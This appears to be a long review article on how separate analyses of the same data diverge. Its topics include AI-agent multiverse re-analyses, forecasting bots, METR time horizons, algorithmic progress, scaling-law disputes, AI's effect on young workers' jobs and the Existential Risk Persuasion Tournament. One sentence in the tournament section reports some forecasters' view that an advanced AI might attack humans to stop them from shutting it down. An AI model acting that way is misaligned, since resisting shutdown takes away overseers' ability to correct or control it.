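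Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. They reproduced the original estimates for all ten and ran 1,755 alternative analyses. They then had a model from OpenAI repeat the whole process. In the table, an analysis supports a paper's conclusion if its estimate is statistically significant and in the same direction as the published one.

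| Paper | Same direction (%) | Supports the conclusion (%) | Supports it in the OpenAI model's run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 72 | 9 | 30 |
| C | 95 | 3 | 6 |
| D, first outcome | 99 | 78 | 0 |
| E | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| F, main result | 100 | 67 | not run |
| G | 95 | 17 | 6 |
| H | 77 | 0 | 38 |
| I | 64 | 10 | 46 |
| J | 93 | 47 | 0 |

As in the human studies, the direction of an effect held up much better than its statistical significance. Paper C studied a treatment given to whole areas but calculated its standard errors at a finer level, which made the result look too precise. With corrected standard errors, the paper's own estimate was no longer significant, although the typical alternative estimate was slightly larger than the published one. Paper E had a more serious problem because its result came entirely from comparisons with groups that had already received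 the treatment. Most of the analyses that avoided those comparisons gave estimates in the opposite direction.

A high level of support can also mislead when the analyses share an error. For Paper J, 91 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place.

The two models reached the same overall verdict on six papers. They differed on how to test for significance in Papers A, D and H. The OpenAI model, for example, classified Paper D as having too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative. On Paper I, it did not propose a correction for trends that began before the treatment, which the first system had applied in every analysis. A multiverse analysis therefore has its own non-standard error, because someone still has to decide which options to include.

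The ten papers are not a representative sample, since Gao and Xiao chose only five of them at random. Low support may also reflect a small dataset rather than a fragile finding. Five of the papers contained explicit claims about their robustness or methods that their own data did not support, which may be the most useful result for readers of research. According to one paper, calculating standard errors at the level of the treatment made no difference, but doing so removed the significance of every main result.

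### Choices that a checklist misses

A multiverse analysis covers only the options that someone has listed. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted from one group of football analyses fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that starts from the code instead. It records each decision, groups decisions that do the same thing, and treats two options as alternatives if one analyst could not sensibly use both in the same script.

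They applied it to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 of the human analyses of the football data. They found 317 points at which analysts had made a choice, but only 17 were both common and seriously contested. Sixty percent of the most common choice points had no counterpart in the categories Bertran and colleagues had used. The choices most closely associated with an agent's verdict included how to calculate standard errors and how to treat players with no skin-tone rating. But the 17 contested choices together predicted only about a quarter of the variation in verdicts.

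The total of 317 is uncertain, because repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. Two complete runs did agree on all 40 choice points that more than ten analyses had reached. Balaji and colleagues also estimate that 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. That figure roughly doubled when they used a different model to compare the code with the report.

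An analysis is hard to repeat exactly when some of its decisions were never written down. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published estimates on immigration. With the original code, the agents matched every number except one apparent misprint. With only a description of the methods, they matched the direction and significance of 69% to 78% of the results but almost none of the exact numbers. The published paper had not explained, for instance, how to treat people who gave no answer about their income.

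### AI forecasters

Forecasts, unlike most data analyses, can eventually be checked against what happened. By 2026 the best AI forecasters were nearly as accurate as skilled humans. But Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the top ten.

Adding forecasters improves an average when their errors cancel out, but can make it worse when the newcomers are less accurate and err in the same direction. Suppose ten good bots out of 274 give an event a 90% chance, the other 264 give it 60%, and it happens. The median of the ten has a Brier score of 0.01, while the median of all 274 has a worse score of 0.16. A larger group of bots is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Some bots will top any ranking by luck, so an organiser should select the good ones on one set of questions and test them on another.

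A bot's good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence that its conditional forecasts are accurate. If a bot gives the probability of an AI accident assuming that governments sign a safety treaty, nobody can score the answer unless governments sign one. Readers can also easily mistake the answer for an estimate of the treaty's effect. Governments might sign only after a frightening incident, so accidents could be more likely in worlds with a treaty even if the treaty itself prevents some.

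Researchers can check whether a bot's forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known. If a bot gives the treaty a 20% chance, and gives an accident a 10% chance with the treaty and a 30% chance without it, it should put the overall chance of an accident at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. A different answer would show that its forecasts conflict, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

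### How independent copies of a model can be

Copies of one model do not always give the same answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models from three companies to analyse how often a Canadian province reappointed people to public posts. The models made 480 attempts in total. Results differed between runs with identical settings, even when the researchers set the models to choose the most probable words. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models had handled details such as missing values in a few distinct ways. Most runs nevertheless matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship.

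This variation is useful, but it does not make the copies independent. Two runs can treat missing values differently and still share a blind spot from their training, so by the effective-number formula, 150 copies may be equivalent to only a few independent analysts. For forecasting bots, an organiser can use questions that have already resolved to estimate how strongly the errors correlate.

Agents that use the same model also tend to choose the same method. In the market experiment, 87% of the agents that used Anthropic's Sonnet model measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price movements. All of those that used its Opus model chose the variance ratio instead. An organiser who ran only one of the two models would have missed most of the disagreement.

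Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two companies. This helps, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same published material, which may already include the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents search the web, as the human teams could, but by then the human teams' results were public. The agents' estimates were close to the human ones, and some of that agreement could have come from training data or a web search.

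Gao and Xiao ran the first stage of their experiment again with 35 Codex agents. The Codex and Claude agents agreed closely where the measure was fairly clear, and both put the yearly fall in the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, at 6.2%. On volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. A study that used only Codex would have made the answer look almost settled, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

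## Separate analyses of the same data about AI

In most disputes about AI, one group publishes a result, and people who doubt it re-analyse the same data or look for similar data, with no organiser to recruit teams or hand out a dataset. This has happened with the questions of how long a task AI agents can complete, how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, how large a language model should be, and whether AI has reduced employment among young Americans.

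These four disputes were hand-picked from cases where somebody disagreed in public, so they can show which analytic choices change an answer, but not how often conclusions about AI hold up. The later analysts had also read the earlier results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that worked independently.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current collection contains 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR recruited software engineers to attempt the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task, and averaged how long the successful attempts took. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, it used an expert's estimate instead.

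METR's original method fits a separate logistic curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, for example, this horizon is 64 minutes, and each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, or 16 minutes.

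METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the AI's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covered 11 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of about seven months. If that trend continued and applied to real work, AI would become able to complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, this could happen as early as the start of 2027.

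### The length of an individual horizon

METR's own checks changed its 50% horizons modestly. When METR corrected the extra term that had made its curves too shallow, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. METR also found that capping task lengths at eight hours would cut those horizons by 10% to 15%. Because horizons double every four to seven months, a 20% cut equals only six to ten weeks of progress.

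The 80% horizon is much less secure. METR thought its estimates should perhaps be 20% higher, but *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent re-analysis, judged them roughly ten times too high. They differ mainly because METR estimated success on a typical task of a given length, while the re-analysis estimated average success across all tasks of that length. Tasks that take a person an hour vary in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time on a third of them, 80% on another third and 20% on the rest. It succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task but only 66% of the time on average, so tasks must be shorter before its average success rate reaches 80%.

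In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a commenter from METR's side compared three estimates of one model's 80% horizon. The model was apparently Claude Opus 4.5. METR's method gave 42 minutes, while the re-analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for the average over all tasks of a given length. The commenter agreed that the average was the right quantity to estimate but could not explain why the re-analysis's figure for it was so low, and the two sides did not agree on a number.

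Nguyen and Fithian questioned another of METR's assumptions, that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for an AI. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AIs in the data, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot.

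They tested this by predicting results on families of tasks they had left out when fitting the curve. Their two models scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. These are older systems, so the finding is more relevant to how steady past progress was than to what current agents can do.

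Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's general ability without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of software ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Repeated attempts by one AI at one task partly duplicate one another, so the data also contain less information than the number of attempts suggests. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

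### The doubling time and whether it has shortened

METR replaced part of its task collection in January 2026, adding longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, using earlier estimates for the oldest models. The choice of period changes the estimate far more. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

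Some critics suspected that METR's method had produced the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a steady doubling follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve, partly because METR adds models that it expects to be at the frontier. The selection of models is a fair concern, but nothing in the method forces horizons to grow at a steady rate, because release dates play no part in fitting the curves. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 replaced the logistic curve with a method that assumes only that success does not rise with task length, and the doubling time was still roughly four months.

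The level of the 80% horizon may be uncertain, but this horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's early doubling times as 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 days for the 50% horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes their level but not their doubling time.

Defining the time horizon differently can change how fast it appears to grow. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success standard becomes harder to meet relative to human performance as tasks get longer. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

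| Analysis | Main choice | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original method | Models released from 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold |
| METR, version 1.1 | New tasks, long-run trend | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| guyko81 | No logistic curve | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Recent growth only | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* | Success relative to people | 1.9 months | 80-fold |

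The last measure is unstable because it depends on where the AI's curve crosses the human one. When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the crossing point enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one such result, equivalent to about 845,000 years. The measure's author accepted that the level is quite sensitive to the human data, but maintained that a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

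Evidence of an acceleration also comes from outside METR's tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. On this scale, frontier progress was 1.95 times as fast from April 2024 as before. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four implies a factor of 1.75. This agreement is encouraging, but Ho and colleagues' detection method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. The measured speedup also fell just short of their threshold of a twofold change.

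The shape of future growth is much less certain. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four kinds of growth curve fit the horizons equally well. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 under exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one form of faster-than-exponential growth. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also notes that there is little data on how far growth might exceed an exponential trend.

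*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) took the opposite position in February, fitting an S-shaped curve to the same horizons. The paper acknowledges that its dataset is small and that the authors did not test the curve on held-out data. The predicted slowdown has not appeared in METR's results. Nguyen and Fithian's version of the plot, which ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows exponential growth.

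METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest systems well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the longest take people about 30 hours and that METR's fitting rule leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. Any error that comes from the tasks themselves affects every re-analysis of METR's data. For instance, the longer tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require collaboration. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor guide to whether an AI would succeed.

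### How fast algorithms reduce the need for compute

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate algorithmic progress, which they define as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. (Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.) They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With the central values of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, it falls about sixfold a year.

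Most of the uncertainty comes from k. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. The first two families implied annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold. Capability rose less with compute in that family, so algorithms had to account for more of the overall progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the range was from no improvement to fiftyfold.

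The estimate also depended on which models represented the frontier. The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the best algorithms for their compute, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

An earlier estimate was about half as high. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how accurately models predict text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The two projects used different measures of capability, but Ho led both, so their teams were not independent.

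In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single rate of progress. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution, and used estimates from the literature for others. Together, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year.

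Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. The factor by which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved on its predecessor grew with compute. Including such effects, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Developers with small and large budgets may therefore have seen very different rates of progress from the same inventions.

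Ho and colleagues assume in their equation that the rate is the same at every scale, but they did not have enough data to test this. So the rival estimates agree that algorithms have reduced the need for compute, but a figure such as "sixfold a year" is incomplete without the capability measure and amount of compute it refers to.

### An earlier disagreement about the size of models

Researchers eventually traced the causes of an older dispute over how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the power at about 0.5. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be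 about 5.4 times as large by the first estimate and about 3.2 times as large by the second.

Each team had trained its own models, so the dispute was about experimental methods as well as analysis. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the procedure one step at a time until they obtained Hoffmann's. Three differences explained the gap. Kaplan's team had left the model's final layer out of its compute count, had increased the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not adjusted the optimiser's settings to each model's size. Hoffmann's team had attributed the gap to the schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training, which turned out not to be essential.

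Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that one of the paper's three estimates fitted the data poorly and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Their corrected estimate agreed with the other two, which strengthened the paper's main conclusion. Neither correction affected the finding, shared by both original teams, that models improve predictably with scale.

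### AI and the employment of young Americans

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced entry-level employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

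The headline measure has changed between versions. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16% after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. They now prefer the simple comparison, which they say needs no modelling choices. It still depends on other analytic choices, such as the starting month and comparing the top two fifths of occupations with the bottom three fifths. The simple measure rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, so the change of measure did not create the growth in the gap.

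Analyses that find little or no effect often use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady over 33 months. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

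These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of its sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in a national total. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

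The choice of data can matter more than the choice of analyst. Thompson reports in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had reached a conclusion close to the sceptics' in an earlier paper based on household survey data. The household survey has too few respondents to reliably track narrow age groups within particular occupations. The payroll sample is much larger, but it overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations.

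Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their records with a larger Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. For the youngest workers, the table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Sector | Payroll records | Census survey (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to 1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
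| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (10.4 to 38.6) |

The overall payroll figure lies far outside the survey's interval, so sampling error in the survey is unlikely to explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, because the survey's overall figure grows to −4.7 without the weights. The close agreement in white-collar services suggests that the payroll pattern is real there. The size of the national effect remains very uncertain.

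Government records from employers give a result closer to the payroll study's. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states rather than occupations. In the most AI-exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

### Whether AI caused the decline

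Analysts who agree that young workers have fared worse still disagree about the cause. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The Census Bureau paper estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

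The choice of starting date matters because of the pandemic. In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30, of which roughly 13 only reversed the earlier gain. By November 2022 the gap had returned to about its earlier level, and exposed occupations then kept declining relative to the least exposed for more than three years. A simple return to normal does not explain that later decline, but other lasting changes might.

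Remote work is one possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring associated with AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations exposed to AI are mostly the same ones people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. When analysed separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either measure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

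They have a plausible explanation, since managers may find it harder to train and supervise inexperienced staff remotely. The timing also fits, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same specification as closely as they could with their payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because of their data. That is probably right, but they also defined junior workers by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job and the worker's career history. When two possible causes overlap this much, these differences in measurement can affect which one appears to explain the fall. Lambert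 and Schindler's simulations suggest that only implausibly large errors in the AI measure could have reversed their result.

Adjusting for education changes the payroll estimate more than any other adjustment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9. In a sample with a shorter history, it fell from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment is right if something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The dispute over ideology among immigration researchers raised the same problem, which analysts cannot resolve from the data alone.

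Unemployment among graduates is a different measure from employment in exposed occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses household survey data up to August 2026. It found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. But graduates who cannot find work in an exposed occupation may take other jobs, and would then not count as unemployed.

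Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* recommends using the share of all young people who have a job, because unemployment figures omit people who have given up looking for work. By that measure, young people without degrees had done slightly worse than graduates. This is evidence against the idea that AI harms only graduates, although displaced graduates may be taking jobs from people without degrees.

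Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be a more direct test, but the ADP records don't allow it because the firms are anonymous. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar age patterns in Denmark, but that changes in employment at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This comparison is also imperfect because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect hiring, and firms that haven't adopted it may already be hiring fewer people because they expect to adopt it.

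## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its accuracy so far

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity this century have to rely on people's judgment, whereas payroll records and test scores can narrow a dispute about what AI has already done. The largest forecasting tournament on such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. Participants made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

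The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate change, and the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The institute advertised for experts and chose them from about 500 applicants, so they were not a random sample of any field. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

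### Stages and rewards

Participants first made forecasts in private. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to compare reasons and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Because the private forecasts came first, the institute could measure how much the discussions changed people's forecasts.

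Participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. They also explained their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words in total. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers.

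The institute set aside money to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for questions that would resolve soon. It also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates had voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. A bonus payable in 2100 would be unlikely to motivate participants, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts, and the institute rewarded them for predicting the two groups' answers well. If participants expect a group to be well informed, a good way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer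 themselves.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the tournament, described a test of reciprocal scoring. His team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the test used short-run questions, on which superforecasters have a good record. If the group being predicted shares an error, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it.

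The headline figures for 2050 and 2100 are participants' own forecasts, for which they received no reward for accuracy.

### Estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans, or about 800 million people, within five years. It defined AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The last column shows how many times higher the experts' median was than the superforecasters'.

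| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Higher figures also circulate, but they cover every cause, not just AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The expert figures come from all the experts, including those who specialised in nuclear weapons or pathogens. These all-cause figures are easy to confuse with the AI forecasts, and Karger himself attached the 6% and 1% to AI at one point in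 his interview.

Estimates within each group also varied widely around the median. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' estimates were between one in a thousand and near certainty.

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for some risks, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004% by 2100. Forecasters can estimate the asteroid risk from how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, but they have no comparable record for AI.

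The two sides also largely agreed about priorities. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They may have believed that AI was receiving too little attention relative to its risk. When asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear weapons first.

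The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts' median date for the arrival of an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

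People with lower estimates of AI risk thought progress might slow, researchers would probably learn to make AI follow human values, and governments or companies would keep risky systems out of use. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people, since even an AI seeking Earth's resources would have little reason to search every remote island and jungle village. People with higher estimates replied that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, and might attack humans to stop them from shutting it down.

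Forecasters' estimates of extinction risk seem to depend heavily on whether powerful AI arrives. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any work people do, would exist by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

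That conclusion is doubtful because the question changed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without specifying a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, with no assumption about AGI, were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts as a whole. So some or all of the apparent increase may come from asking about a different outcome.

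### Why four months of argument changed so little

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points because the experts lowered their estimate, but it was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

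Even this small change may not have come from persuasion. Karger suggested that news about AI safety during the tournament could have reassured the experts. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, but nobody can check this.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had carefully updated their beliefs on each new piece of evidence, but less surprising if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when outcomes would come too late to embarrass them. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long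 run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The first of these findings has another plausible explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after it passes a certain level of ability would expect the next few years to look fairly normal. Both findings also concern the worried participants, so they don't explain why the sceptics didn't change their minds.

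A simpler possibility is that the debate was not good enough. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some exchanges, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were only one person's opinion. Participants had dozens of questions to answer and argued in writing online, and no one steered them towards the source of a disagreement. Some said afterwards that they had lost energy by the time they met the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller study devoted to the disagreement about AI, which gave people much more time to understand each other.

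Arguments about AI may also not have addressed the participants' underlying disagreement. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and pathogens. If these estimates reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, a good argument about AI alone will not change them much. But Karger pointed out that AI could itself increase the risk of nuclear or biological disaster, in which case a person's estimates should rise and fall together.

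### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The total of 172 probably counts a question once for each forecast date.

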